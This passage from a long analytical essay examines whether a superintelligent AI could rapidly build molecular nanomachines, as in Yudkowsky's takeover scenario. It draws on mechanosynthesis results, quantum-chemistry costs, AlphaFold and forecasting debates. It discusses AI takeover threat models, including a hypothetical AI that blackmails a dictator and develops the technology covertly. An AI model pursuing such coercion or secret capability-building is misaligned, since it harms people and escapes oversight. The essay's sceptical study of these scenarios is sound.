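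In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) worked on bare silicon, where the tool sometimes left its pair of carbon atoms on the surface and sometimes tore out a silicon atom. They replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon, which holds the pair more tightly, and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed silicon every time. They used it to cut an L shape by removing about ten atoms in sequence, and in one case they noticed a stray silicon atom and went back to remove it.

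| Operation | Temperature | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | 4 K | 27 of 28 |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 |
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | 4 K | 184 of 197 |
| Place a second pair beside it | 4 K | 71 of 73 |
| Extend one pair to four atoms | 4 K | 45 of 49 |
| Extend the neighbouring pair to four atoms | 4 K | 27 of 32 |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 4 K | 63 of 63 |
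| The same, at the temperature of liquid nitrogen | 77 K | 100 of 100 |

These results are impressive for single reactions, but building a machine takes very long sequences of reactions. Building two four-atom chains side by side takes four placements. If the steps succeed independently at the rates in the table, the chance of completing all four is 0.93 × 0.97 × 0.92 × 0.84, or about 70 per cent. At 93 per cent a step, only about one attempt in a thousand would get through a hundred steps without a mistake. Drexler's crude minimal assembler could tolerate one error in 100 million operations, and the present error rate for placing carbon is about one in 15. Even the perfect score for removing silicon does not rule out a failure rate of 3 per cent, because a tool that unreliable would still have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding a hundred times in a row. Operators can inspect and repair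 their work between steps, which helps, but so far they have repaired only simple mistakes.

The experiments also show how little the calculations could predict. In the simplified model that Cowie and colleagues used, the bond between germanium and carbon was slightly stronger than the new bond between carbon and silicon, at 5.200 electronvolts against 5.139. On those figures alone, the tool should tend to keep its carbon, but in practice it usually released it. The difference is too small for the model to predict the outcome reliably, and the researchers learned what the tool would do by testing it hundreds of times.

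*Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary written for people interested in cryonics, presents the results as substantial support for Drexler in his dispute with Smalley. That is right about the "sticky fingers" objection, at least for this tool on this surface, because the tool held a reactive fragment, carried it to a chosen spot and released it. The results do less to weaken Smalley's other objection, that only a very short list of reactions would work reliably. The company's list now includes removing hydrogen, removing silicon, placing carbon pairs and joining one pair to another. The commentary itself points out that the work proceeds one operation at a time and that each operation alters the tool. A factory would therefore have to reload its tools.

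There are also reasons to be cautious about the evidence. All three experimental papers are preprints, their authors work or have worked for the company, and the company has filed patents on the work. Blue and colleagues treat their data as the company's intellectual property and do not release it publicly, though academics can ask for it. They identify what they have made by comparing microscope images with simulated ones, which cannot determine every detail of the bonding. It would help a lot if another laboratory repeated the experiments.

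An older technique called hydrogen lithography is closer to practical use. The operator coats silicon with hydrogen, knocks selected atoms off with electrons from a microscope tip, and then lets in a gas that sticks only where the hydrogen is missing. Barrera and colleagues note that researchers have used this technique to make single-atom transistors and components for quantum computers. But the gas molecules arrive at random angles, and researchers have shown placement precise to a single atom for only a few elements, including phosphorus and arsenic. The technique also only puts particular atoms into a chip and does not build up a solid object from parts.

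### One atom at a time

Speed is an even bigger problem than accuracy. Diamond has about 176 atoms in each cubic nanometre. A cube one micrometre on a side, which is about the size of a bacterium and so of Yudkowsky's replicators, contains a billion cubic nanometres. The number of atoms is therefore

176 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹¹.

A single tool that placed one atom a second would take about 5,600 years to build the cube.

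Present tools are far slower than that. The published papers give success rates rather than building speeds, but operators must find a fresh molecule, remove its cap, line it up, approach in small steps and take a new image after each step. If the procedure took an hour for each pair of carbon atoms, which is only a guess, the cube would take about ten million years.

One remedy is to use many tools. Finishing the cube in a day at one atom a second would take about two million of them, all working without interfering with each other. The Collaboration planned for parallel manufacturing for this reason. Another remedy is to have the tools build more tools. Drexler's minimal assembler has 20 million atoms, so at one atom a second it would take almost eight months to copy itself. Starting from one, it would take 21 doublings, or about 13 years, to reach two million, which is much less than 5,600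 years but still too slow for an AI trying to cause a catastrophe quickly.

The remaining gain has to come from faster tools. At the million operations a second that Drexler proposed, an assembler of that size could copy itself in 20 seconds, and a single tool could build the cube in about two days. The recent experiments come nowhere near that rate. They use a large microscope in an ultra-high vacuum, cooled with liquid helium or nitrogen, to move one tool at a time. A slightly faster microscope would not be enough, because Drexler's speeds depend on moving parts only nanometres across, which nobody can yet build.

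### DNA, proteins and cells

The soft route avoids much of this difficulty because biological molecules assemble themselves in enormous numbers at once. In DNA origami, short strands of DNA pin a long strand into a chosen shape. Researchers have made spheres, cubes and tiny flasks this way, and one team used a DNA device to target tumours in mice. Others have made molecular machines with moving parts. A British team used ordinary organic molecules to build an arm that picks up a cargo at one site, swings round and puts it down at another. Changes in the acidity of the surrounding liquid drive the arm.

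These devices are programmable in a limited sense. A designer can specify almost any shape within certain sizes, and the DNA will usually fold into it. But the folded object cannot then make something else from instructions. The molecular arm can move its cargo between two places, a much simpler task than choosing among many parts and joining them in order.

Protein design is moving faster. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer. In *Which Future?*, an essay on the risks of powerful technology, Nielsen (2026) writes that AI models that predict protein structures are becoming useful for design, though with significant limits. Most designed proteins do one job, such as sticking to a particular target or speeding up a reaction. A programmable builder is much more complicated. The nearest thing to one in nature is the ribosome, which in bacteria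 contains more than 50 proteins and three strands of RNA that have to fit together and coordinate their movements. A device that used proteins to position reactive carbon would need similar coordination and a way to protect the carbon from water.

This gap limits how much the silicon experiments can help with bootstrapping. The company's tools stay reactive because they sit in a near-perfect vacuum. A protein machine works in water, where a carbon pair with its cap removed would quickly react with something else. The recent work shows that hard tools can do mechanosynthesis when a large instrument holds them, but it doesn't show how soft tools such as protein machines could start doing it.

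Living cells copy themselves, and biologists can now rewrite them extensively. In 2016 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with only 473 genes, fewer than any organism known to grow on its own in the laboratory. The team wrote its genome from scratch but had to put it into an existing cell, whose ribosomes read it. Nobody knew what nearly a third of the genes did, even though the cell could not thrive without them. Nielsen, who is not a biologist, reports that experts disagree sharply about how soon AI can design living things. He thinks artificial cells made from scratch "certainly aren't coming tomorrow".

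In the most striking recent result, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported in September 2025 the first complete working virus genomes written by AI. The viruses infect only bacteria, and the designs were based on a well-known virus with 11 genes. This is a real advance because the genes had to work together, but only 16 of the roughly 300 designs tested could infect bacteria and multiply, even with a natural virus to start from. A virus is also a poor model for a general builder. It has no ribosomes, so it can multiply only by taking over a cell that has them, and the cell then makes mostly more virus.

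Separately, these technologies provide most of the abilities the scenario requires. DNA folds into chosen shapes, designed proteins carry out particular reactions, cells reproduce, and AI can write a small genome. The missing ability is making hard parts with a soft machine. An AI might not need this ability to do harm, since cells and viruses are already dangerous, but that danger does not depend on molecular nanotechnology.

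### How past forecasts turned out

People who expected molecular nanotechnology have mostly expected it too soon. Yudkowsky wrote in 1999 that Drexler gave a "ballpark figure of 2015" in 1995. Yudkowsky suspected the timetable had since shortened, and added, "My own guess would be no later than 2010." This guess was about when the technology would arrive, and is separate from the catastrophe forecast he made the same year. Both 2010 and 2015 passed without the technology.

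The Nanofactory Collaboration hoped to have working mechanosynthesis, programmable assembly and large-scale parallel assembly by about 2023, followed by commercial nanofactories by 2030. Its website suggested that complex medical nanorobots might be possible "perhaps by the 2020s". By 2026 its founders' successors at CBN Nano Technologies had built a four-atom chain on silicon, which achieves part of the mechanosynthesis goal, but on a different material from the one planned.

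The Collaboration did attach the condition that a focused effort would receive $1 million to $5 million a year. By its own estimate, participants contributed time and equipment worth about $0.2 million a year from 2001 to 2007 and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010. A shortage of funds explains some of the delay, but less of what happened in Nottingham, where Moriarty had funding and a good laboratory and still lost ten months to blunt tips and bad surfaces.

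Drexler and Chris Phoenix made a more careful forecast in interviews for GiveWell's 2015 review. They thought it might take less than a decade to develop atomically precise manufacturing that could change society or pose substantial risks, given heavy investment and agreement on how to proceed. Neither condition was met in the decade that followed, so the forecast is hard to judge. Moriarty, Jones and the biophysicist Adam Marblestone all told GiveWell that the technology was further off. Jones blamed slow progress mainly on the difficulty of the science, while Drexler blamed disagreement about whether the technology was feasible and how to develop it.

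Official forecasts were also optimistic, but they were vaguer and have held up better. In 2006 Mihail Roco, an adviser to the US National Science Foundation, said that advanced applications such as artificial organs and nanorobots would probably take 10 to 30 years, which means they would arrive between 2016 and 2036. He also expected systems of molecular devices to emerge after 2015–2020. DNA devices arguably count, but they are much simpler than the molecular computers and robots he had in mind.

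The sceptics have made mistakes too. A reaction similar to the one Moriarty called practically near-impossible in 2004 now works more than 90% of the time, although it uses a different tool and silicon instead of diamond. As recently as 2023, he said that nobody had used a scanning probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. The four-atom chains are a small step in that direction, because the second pair of atoms went onto the first and not directly onto the silicon. That experiment came 22 years after the 2004 simulation, but only a few people were working on the problem for most of that time, so the delay is weak evidence about how long a much larger effort would take.

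## Could a superintelligence design them without long experiments?

CBN Nano Technologies found out what its tools would do by trying them hundreds of times. Yudkowsky's scenario needs a superintelligence to get by with far fewer trials, because fast thinking does not make a trial any shorter. If *D* is the time it takes to develop a new machine, then roughly

*D* = *C* / *s* + *n*τ

Here *C* is the amount of thinking the project needs, in years at human speed, and *s* is how many times faster the AI thinks. The project goes through *n* design-build-test cycles one after another, each taking a time τ. At the speedup of 10,000 that Yudkowsky and Soares use, a century of thought takes less than four days, so *D* is close to *n*τ. The length of a cycle depends on laboratories and suppliers, and the number of cycles depends on how much an AI could work out beforehand from existing data, simulation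 and thought.

### Why nobody can simulate a machine exactly

Physicists have known since the 1920s that the Schrödinger equation determines how electrons behave, and therefore which chemical bonds form and break. But electrons repel each other, so nobody can work out what one of them does without considering all the others. An exact description needs a number for every combination of positions the electrons could occupy. With *N* electrons and *K* possible positions along each of the three dimensions, that makes *K*³ᴺ numbers. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. Even with only ten positions along each dimension, the description contains 10⁸⁴ numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

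Chemists save a lot of this work by giving the electrons a limited set of standard shapes, called orbitals, and counting the ways the electrons can fill them. In *Breaking the Quadrillion Determinant Barrier in Numerically Exact Configuration Interaction*, Shayit, Liao and colleagues (2025) reported the largest exact calculation of this kind up to that time, for a single magnesium atom. There are about 10¹⁵ ways to put magnesium's 12 electrons into 100 orbitals, and the calculation ran on 1,500 nodes of a supercomputer for 8.6 hours. Two magnesium atoms in the same detail would have about 6 × 10³⁰ arrangements.

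Even much better algorithms let these calculations handle only a few more electrons. *Go Green* (2024) describes the previous record, a calculation on propane, a molecule of 11 atoms, with a very coarse set of orbitals. It involved 1.3 × 10¹² arrangements and took 256 nodes almost five days. Shayit and colleagues handled nearly a thousand times as many arrangements in less than a tenth of the time, though on about six times as many nodes. But at the level of detail they used for magnesium, each extra electron multiplies the number of arrangements by about 20, so a thousandfold improvement allows roughly two more electrons.

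### What the approximations cost

In practice chemists approximate. The method they trust most for ordinary molecules is CCSD(T), a form of coupled cluster theory. It starts from a simple picture in which each electron responds only to the average effect of the others, then corrects for the way pairs and triples of electrons avoid each other. *High-performance parallel implementation of high-order coupled-cluster theories* (2026) calls it the "gold standard" of quantum chemistry. The computation it requires grows as the seventh power of the size of the system, so doubling the system takes 2⁷, or 128, times as much computation, and a system ten times as big takes ten million times as much. *Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry?* (2025) gives the usual growth rates for methods that need less computation.

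| Method | How it treats electrons | Growth of cost | Cost of doubling the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density functional theory | Uses their overall density | *N*³ | 8 times |
| Hartree–Fock | Each feels the average of the others | *N*⁴ | 16 times |
| CCSD | Adds corrections for pairs | *N*⁶ | 64 times |
| CCSD(T) | Adds an estimate for triples | *N*⁷ | 128 times |
| Exact, within a set of orbitals | Counts every arrangement | Factorial | About 6 × 10¹⁵ times for magnesium |

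Critics of the nanotechnology scenario sometimes exaggerate these limits. One entrepreneur in the field wrote that seventh-power methods could handle nothing bigger than helium. Fajen, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating CCSD(T) on Graphical Processing Units (GPUs)*, calculated the triples correction for a 63-atom piece of DNA in under eight hours on one computer with eight graphics processors. An older program had used 28,000 node-hours on the same molecule. This suggests a saving of roughly 3,500 times, though the machines were very different. Because computing time grows with the seventh power of a molecule's size, that saving allows a molecule about three times as big.

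Nanomachines are much bigger than the piece of DNA. One atom-by-atom design for a robot arm like Drexler's has 2,596 atoms, according to the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That is 41 times as many as the DNA has, so the calculation would take 41⁷, or about 2 × 10¹¹, times as long. The same computer would need nearly 200 million years, or about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations at its peak speed, to find the energy of the arm in one frozen position.

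Nobody would do it that way, because distant electrons have little effect on each other and a program can treat them separately. Fajen and colleagues note that such methods already reach hundreds of atoms with almost the same accuracy. *Advancing Surface Chemistry with Large-Scale Ab-Initio Quantum Many-Body Simulations* (2024) describes a way of splitting up the problem so that the amount of computation grows only in proportion to size, at least between about 2,000 and 15,000 orbitals. Above that range, a different part of the calculation dominates and the amount of computation grows faster. The seventh-power scaling therefore comes from one family of algorithms, and a superintelligence might well find better ones.

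Accuracy is a harder problem than size. Chemists call a calculated energy accurate if it is within 1 kilocalorie per mole of the true value, a margin of about 1.7 times *kT* at room temperature. A reaction's speed depends exponentially on its energy barrier, so an error of that size changes the predicted speed by a factor of five at room temperature. At the temperature of liquid nitrogen, where some of the recent silicon experiments took place, the factor is nearly 700. To see whether their tool would release its carbon, Cowie and colleagues compared two bond energies that differed by only about 1.4 kilocalories per mole.

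CCSD(T) is also least reliable when bonds are breaking, which is where its accuracy matters most for mechanosynthesis. It works well when one arrangement of the electrons dominates, and that often stops being true while a bond breaks. For the attraction between large flat carbon molecules, corrections beyond CCSD(T) can make up a significant part of the calculated value. Methods that take less computation do worse. The simplest version of density functional theory often gets a crystal's band gap (the range of energies that its electrons cannot have) wrong by a factor of two or more. In a 2006 comparison, a method that takes much more computation was still off by 8 per cent for diamond.

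### A trillion steps for a millisecond

A working machine also has to move. Simulations of moving molecules, known as molecular dynamics, calculate the force on every atom, shift the atoms slightly and calculate again. Each step can cover only about a femtosecond, or 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, because atoms vibrate so quickly that a longer step would miss the motion. Many proteins take about a millisecond to fold. The number of steps is then

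10⁻³ / 10⁻¹⁵ = 10¹²

At a thousand steps a second, the simulation would take 32 years. Extra processors can speed up each step, but the steps have to happen in order.

Drexler's machines would be easier to simulate than a folding protein. At a million operations a second, one operation lasts a microsecond, and simulating it takes a billion steps, or about 12 days of computing. The bonds change in a tiny fraction of that microsecond, so a designer could use the slow quantum calculation only for the moment of contact and treat the rest as simple mechanics. This works if the designer knows which moments need the quantum calculation, but it would miss a side reaction that happens once in a million operations at another point in the cycle.

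### Choosing parts that are easy to predict

Yudkowsky's main answer to these numbers is that a designer does not have to predict every molecule. In 2008 he claimed only that an AI could solve protein folding for special proteins, chosen because they fold predictably. Engineers routinely work without predicting every detail. A plumber can rely on water reaching the tap without calculating every swirl in the pipe. A chip designer simulates one transistor in detail, then treats it as a simple component in a circuit with millions of them. Drexler did something similar when he analysed computers made of sliding rods instead of electronics.

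This is a strong reply to the argument about computing requirements. The growth rates in the table are for methods that must work for any molecule, but the designer needs only one working machine. If a part is large, stiff and slow-moving, its bonds are unlikely to break, and mechanical models that need much less computation can predict its behavior. Most of a nanofactory's frame, gears and bearings could be like that.

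The tip of a tool could not, because its purpose is to make some bonds break before others. The silicon experiments used a small rigid tool in a vacuum close to absolute zero, which made the reaction about as easy to predict as such a reaction can be, but the simple model still pointed towards the wrong answer. In the earlier work on diamond, two simulations of the same germanium tool gave different estimates of how often it would work. The first stage of bootstrapping is even harder to predict, because its tools are made of protein and work in water. The comparison with transistors also omits the fact that chip designers can trust their models because people have made and measured an enormous number of transistors.

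### AlphaFold as evidence for both sides

Yudkowsky thinks that AlphaFold 2 discredits this kind of pessimism. He says that in 2008, predicting the structure of proteins looked to him like the hardest step in the plan. The reasons for thinking it impossible resembled the ones above. Folding takes too many steps to simulate, and computer scientists had proved that simplified versions of the problem are NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves the worst cases in a reasonable time. In 2020, AlphaFold 2, which was much less capable than a human scientist in most respects, predicted the shapes of most natural proteins, usually to high accuracy, without simulating the folding.

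He is right that a problem can be hopeless by direct calculation and still have a shortcut. But AlphaFold found its shortcut by learning from the Protein Data Bank, an archive of structures that biologists had been measuring in laboratories since the 1970s. It also compares each protein with its relatives in other species, because amino acids that touch each other tend to mutate together. No comparable archive exists for diamondoid tools, and a tool that nobody has made has no evolutionary relatives to compare it with.

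AlphaFold is therefore good evidence that AI can get much more out of existing measurements than experts expect, but weak evidence about a field with hardly any measurements. A designer also can't tell from a protein's shape alone whether it will do its job next to a hundred other new parts.

### Can calculations replace the missing measurements?

One possible substitute for experiments is to train an AI on calculated examples instead of measured ones. Chemists do this with force fields, which are quick formulas for the forces between atoms. They run a slow method on many small groups of atoms, train a model to reproduce the results, and use the model on bigger systems. Fajen and colleagues built their faster program partly to produce such training data, and used it to calculate how strongly each of the ten possible stacks of neighbouring DNA base pairs holds together. Some of these models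 work beyond their training data. One trained on simulated crystals predicted the behaviour of liquids and gases well.

Some predictions already work without new measurements, mainly where small pieces of a system behave like the whole and the computationally demanding method behind the predictions is known to be reliable. But a trained model reproduces the errors in its training data. For a new tool tip, researchers do not know how large those errors are until they compare the prediction with an experiment.

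The AI-written viruses of 2025 are a useful test of how far prediction can reduce the number of cycles. About 16 of roughly 300 designs, or 5 per cent, worked. At that rate, a designer who orders about 55 candidates together has a 95 per cent chance that at least one works, so one cycle may be enough. This supports Yudkowsky's view, although the designers started from a natural virus and used models trained on a large number of natural genomes.

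The calculation changes when one machine has to build the next. Suppose a plan has five stages, each with the same 5 per cent success rate, and the right design for each stage depends on which design worked in the stage before. Preparing for every combination in advance would require 55⁵, or about 500 million, versions. Testing one stage at a time takes five cycles of 55 candidates each, or 275 in total. That is still far fewer cycles than human engineers would expect to need, but it requires more than one laboratory order.

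### The one-shot argument

In 2023 a critic of Yudkowsky argued that making nanobots is not a "one-shot" process. A very intelligent system could learn more from each experiment than people do, the critic said, but it could not learn from experiments that nobody had done. It would need good laboratories to build prototypes and report exactly how they failed. *Contra EY* likewise breaks the 2022 plan into engineering steps and finds that the plan tacitly assumes the AI can carry them out without much trial and error.

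The critic argued that an experienced engineer can design a complicated circuit board that works the first time because every chip on it comes with a tested specification, whereas nanomachines have no catalogue of tested parts. He also doubted that an AI could secretly get the data it needs from research with some other purpose, because the data would be so specific to its machines.

He accepted that such machines might be possible and that an AI might have easier ways to kill everyone. He claimed only that people could delay nanobots by years if they wanted to. He also listed developments that could weaken his argument over the following decades, including automated factories, better robots, more research on nanomachines, and quantum computers able to simulate them.

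People on the other side think "no data" is too strong. The internet already contains a huge number of measurements, including the heating curve of water, and an AI could use them to check its simulations. In a related debate, one participant imagined 10,000 of the smartest scientists and engineers, immortal and with perfect memories, thinking about nanotechnology for a billion years. They could use up to 10³⁰ computer operations but could not do any interesting experiments. He guessed that they might have a 40 per cent chance of producing a working design. His opponent answered, "No, absolutely not", and compared the task to guessing how many fingers he was holding up behind his back.

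The comparison with fingers is poor because a molecule's behaviour follows from an equation the scientists already have, whereas nothing they know has any bearing on the number of fingers. They mainly need more computing power, and an experiment is an easy way to get the answer to a calculation too large to run. The 10³⁰ operations in the thought experiment would be enough for about one conventional gold-standard calculation of the energy of the 2,596-atom arm. The scientists would have to spend their billion years looking for better shortcuts, and nobody knows whether good enough ones exist.

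An AI can't calculate which impurities are in a particular vial, whether a technician contaminated the sample or which published results are wrong. It can guard against some of these problems by choosing a design that tolerates mistakes, but it can find out about the rest only from people or equipment in the laboratory.

### How much could thought reduce testing?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments would slow a superintelligence down. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare the problem to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, not 18 minutes, because the shopping still takes an hour. But they think the comparison understates the speedup, because a better thinker can also find ways to do less experimenting.

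They give several examples. Some AIs learn to control robots entirely in simulation. An AI that wanted many drugs could order a single bacterium with the genes to make all of them, or avoid waiting for slow human technicians by designing a bacterium that takes instructions by radio. In the formula, the simulations and the single order reduce *n*, while the radio reduces τ. But somebody would first have to develop the radio-controlled bacterium, which is itself a difficult new machine.

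Their historical cases are less favourable than they suggest. The Human Genome Project was supposed to take 15 years and took 13, and researchers did most of the mapping in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. This shows how much faster work can go with better tools, but people spent the previous eleven years developing them. Space probes have to work without repairs, so engineers think harder before launch and rely less on trial and error. They can do this because they test the parts on the ground, sometimes for years.

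Einstein's general relativity is a fair example of thought getting ahead of experiment, but he faced a different kind of problem from a designer of nanomachines. Yudkowsky and Soares write that eight years passed before anyone tested the theory on new data, in the eclipse of 1919, though Einstein finished it in 1915, less than four years earlier. In their view, careful thinkers did not need to wait, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's did not. But Einstein was looking for an unknown law and had good measurements of Mercury, while a designer of nanomachines knows the law and lacks measurements of the machine.

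They also suggest preparing for every possibility. They report that engineers who were unsure about relativity gave the first GPS satellites two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that did not. This is easy with one yes-or-no question, but 20 independent questions have 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of answers, and a single machine can't include a backup for each.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede, when writing about Freitas's artificial blood cell, that the first idea for a very new and complex design is "almost guaranteed to run into issues somewhere". This matters more than any of these examples because, if it holds for a superintelligence too, *n* is greater than one. They think the testing phase would still be short, and they may be right, but they do not estimate how many cycles it would take.

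### Kokotajlo and titotal

The most useful attempt to quantify the disagreement came in a 2023 exchange between Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress who has worked at OpenAI, and a computational physicist who writes as titotal. Before the exchange, titotal had gone through the 2022 plan step by step and estimated a more than 99 per cent chance that at least one step could not be got right by calculation with little or no experiment. titotal described the ratings of the individual steps as guesses.

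Kokotajlo asked whether a million superintelligences could develop the technology in a few years, and he thought the slow progress of human researchers was irrelevant to that question. He argued that a galactic empire of superintelligences could surely do it in a million years if it was possible at all, so the real question was how much they would need of three inputs: "genius" (original insight), experiments and computing power. He expected insight to be plentiful but was torn about which of the other two would run short.

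| Question | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| Is a diamondoid nanofactory possible in principle? | About 80% | No separate figure |
| Is some self-replicator much better than ordinary life possible, in any material? | About 95% | Above 95% for one more impressive than bacteria and viruses, with no view on how much more |
| Could a million superintelligences build a powerful nanofactory in a few years? | About 50% | Probably not |
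| Would it be diamondoid? | About 5% | 0 to 10% that the diamondoid route works |
| What would hold them back? | Experiments or computing | Experiments |

titotal saw a dilemma for the AIs. If they relied on people to do the laboratory work, it would go at a human pace, and if they wanted to do without people, they would first have to build an automated laboratory, which itself takes people and time. Kokotajlo replied that people following an AI's instructions need not work at the usual human pace. He thought that AIs with an obedient nation behind them might build the laboratory in less than a year, and would need a few years at most.

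Kokotajlo suggested handling the uncertainty by spreading it over many orders of magnitude. As an illustration, he gave the first tenfold increase in research a 5 per cent chance of being enough, the second 5 per cent of what remained, and so on. After *k* tenfold increases, the chance of success is

*P* = 1 − 0.95ᵏ

A million AIs that each think 10,000 times as fast as a person do 10¹⁰ times as much thinking as one person. That is ten tenfold increases, which at 5 per cent each give a 40 per cent chance. Experiments are much harder to multiply. Running a thousand times as many would take an enormous programme, but that is only three tenfold increases and gives a 14 per cent chance. A 50 per cent chance takes about 14 tenfold increases. The 5 per cent was only an example, so this does not refute Kokotajlo's estimate, but it shows that the chance depends heavily on whether thought or experiment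 is the scarce input.

Even if Kokotajlo is right, his 50 per cent estimate does not support the fast, secret version of the scenario. He was imagining a million systems working for years with a country's resources, and he said that doing it covertly would probably be much harder. He also did not assume that the AIs would need nanotechnology to take over. His estimate and titotal's prediction of an experimental bottleneck could both be correct.

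Both openly acknowledged that they had little basis for their numbers. Other claims in the debate have better support, but that support doesn't always cover the most important part.

| Premise | Argued or guessed? |
|---|---|
| Nobody can simulate a whole nanomachine exactly | Argued, from the mathematics |
| Present methods cannot reliably predict what a new tool tip will do | Argued, with experiments on a few tools |
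| A designer can avoid parts that are hard to predict | Argued for stiff structures; guessed for tool tips and the first protein machines |
| An AI can find accurate shortcuts without new measurements | Guessed, with AlphaFold as a partial precedent |
| The testing phase would be short | Guessed, with no estimate of the number of cycles |
| The testing phase would take years | Guessed, from the pace of present laboratories |
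| A million superintelligences have a 50% chance within a few years | Guessed, as Kokotajlo says himself |

*The missing half of AI futurism debates*, from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, proposes replacing guesses like these with research. It argues that people have spent too much effort on how capable AIs will become and too little on how hard each technology is to develop. It recommends defining one technology precisely, then specifying how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what physical equipment they control. titotal had suggested modelling a similar scenario for nanotechnology, starting with an AI that blackmails the dictator of a small country into funding the research. Kokotajlo liked the idea, but neither of them had the energy to do it.

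## How long would the equipment and production take?

Nobody knows how many design-build-test cycles a nanofactory would need, but a hypothetical project shows why the number matters. If the project took 500 two-week cycles, each depending on the result of the one before, it would last 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years. If half of that time was spent interpreting tests and designing the next version, and the other half making and testing it, an infinitely fast thinker would still need 9.6 years for the making and testing.

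Yudkowsky and Soares believe an AI could think at least 10,000 times as fast as a human. At 10,000 times human speed, a week of thought takes one minute, so the thinking for all 500 cycles takes just over eight hours. Even instant thought would save only those eight hours. At 100 times human speed, the thinking would take 35 days, so the faster AI would save about five weeks in a project that lasts nearly ten years.

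Computer scientists know the general rule as Amdahl's law. If thinking takes up a fraction *f* of a project and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

This factor can never exceed 2 if thinking is half the work, or 10 if it is nine-tenths. Yudkowsky's 2008 timescale of about a week would require the 19-year project to go 1,000 times faster. Even if thought were instant, each cycle of making and testing would then have to take 20 minutes or less.

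### What would shorten the project

Besides thinking quickly, an AI could develop several parts at once, shorten each test, or learn enough from each test to need fewer. These changes would save much more time than quick thinking alone.

| Speed of thought | Cycles in a row | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 500 | 2 weeks | 19 years |
| Instant | 500 | 1 week | 9.6 years |
| Instant, with ten parts developed side by side | 50 | 1 week | 11.5 months |
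| Instant | 500 | 1 day | 16 months |
| Human | 20 | 2 weeks | 9 months |
| Instant | 20 | 1 week | 4.6 months |
| Instant | 20 | 1 day | 20 days |

A project that needs only 20 cycles takes nine months at human speed, less than a twelfth of the time 500 cycles would take with instant thought. So the scenario depends much more on how well the AI thinks than on how fast. If a superintelligence needed only 20 cycles where people need 500, and could finish each test in a day, the work would take less than three weeks.

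Each of these changes has limits. Separate teams can work on a bearing and a pump at the same time, but the stages of bootstrapping still have to happen in order. Some tests also take longer than others. A microscope operator can see within minutes whether a carbon pair has landed on silicon, but a designed protein has to be ordered, made and shipped before anyone can test it. How much the AI could reduce the number of cycles depends largely on how well simulation can replace trials.

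The totals in the table range from 20 days to 19 years, so people who disagree this much about the scenario may agree about AI and disagree only about how long the laboratory work would take.

### Why critics expect years

In 2022 one critic argued that AI takeover scenarios treat new technology as if it came from thinking alone. Building something new also takes precision factories, particular raw materials, long rounds of testing and practical knowledge that people gain only by doing the work. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, and a new chip takes years to go from design to manufacture. The critic concluded that even an AI would need years to design and build a working nanofactory, and that doing it in secret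 would be harder still.

These examples show how long people take, with ordinary budgets and working hours, to build some very large machines. They don't set a minimum time for a small machine designed by an AI much cleverer than people. But a nanofactory could also take longer, because nobody has built one before, whereas engineers already knew how to build fighter aircraft when they started on the F-35.

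The critic also doubted that more intelligence would speed up science much. The number of academic papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, without any clear acceleration in scientific or economic progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, explains a similar pattern differently. It cites an estimate that the effective number of researchers grew about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020 while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate, and argues that people find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more effort. If so, progress would have slowed without the extra researchers. The number of papers alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

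A defender of the scenario replied to the critic that someone who is clever enough and knows what to do can skip most of the trial and error. The defender's example was speedrunners, people who compete to finish a video game as fast as possible. They are usually much faster than other good players, even when they don't exploit bugs. But speedrunners know what to do because they have played the same game many times, and the AI would lack that kind of practice. The defender expected the step from roughly human-level AI to swarms of nanobots to take between a day and five years, a range that overlaps with the critic's own forecast.

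In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, tries to work out what would hold back a very capable AI. He imagines millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He lists five things that would still limit it:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments have to follow one another.
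- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- Laws, habits and institutions slow things down.
- The laws of physics allow no exceptions.

In the 500-cycle project, the speed of the outside world determines how long each test takes, while missing data and complexity affect how many tests are needed. Amodei guesses that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. A tenfold speedup like that would cut the hypothetical project from 19 years to just under two. He is "very skeptical" that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one, because too many experiments and new instruments would have to work the first time.

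His reasons for optimism apply better to a whole field than to one machine. He thinks most of the major discoveries in biology are independent of each other, so AIs could pursue many of them at once. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR since the 1980s but took about 25 years to see how to use it, and a clever reader of the existing literature might have seen it sooner. Building a nanofactory requires a chain of inventions, so progress on unrelated discoveries would do little to speed it up.

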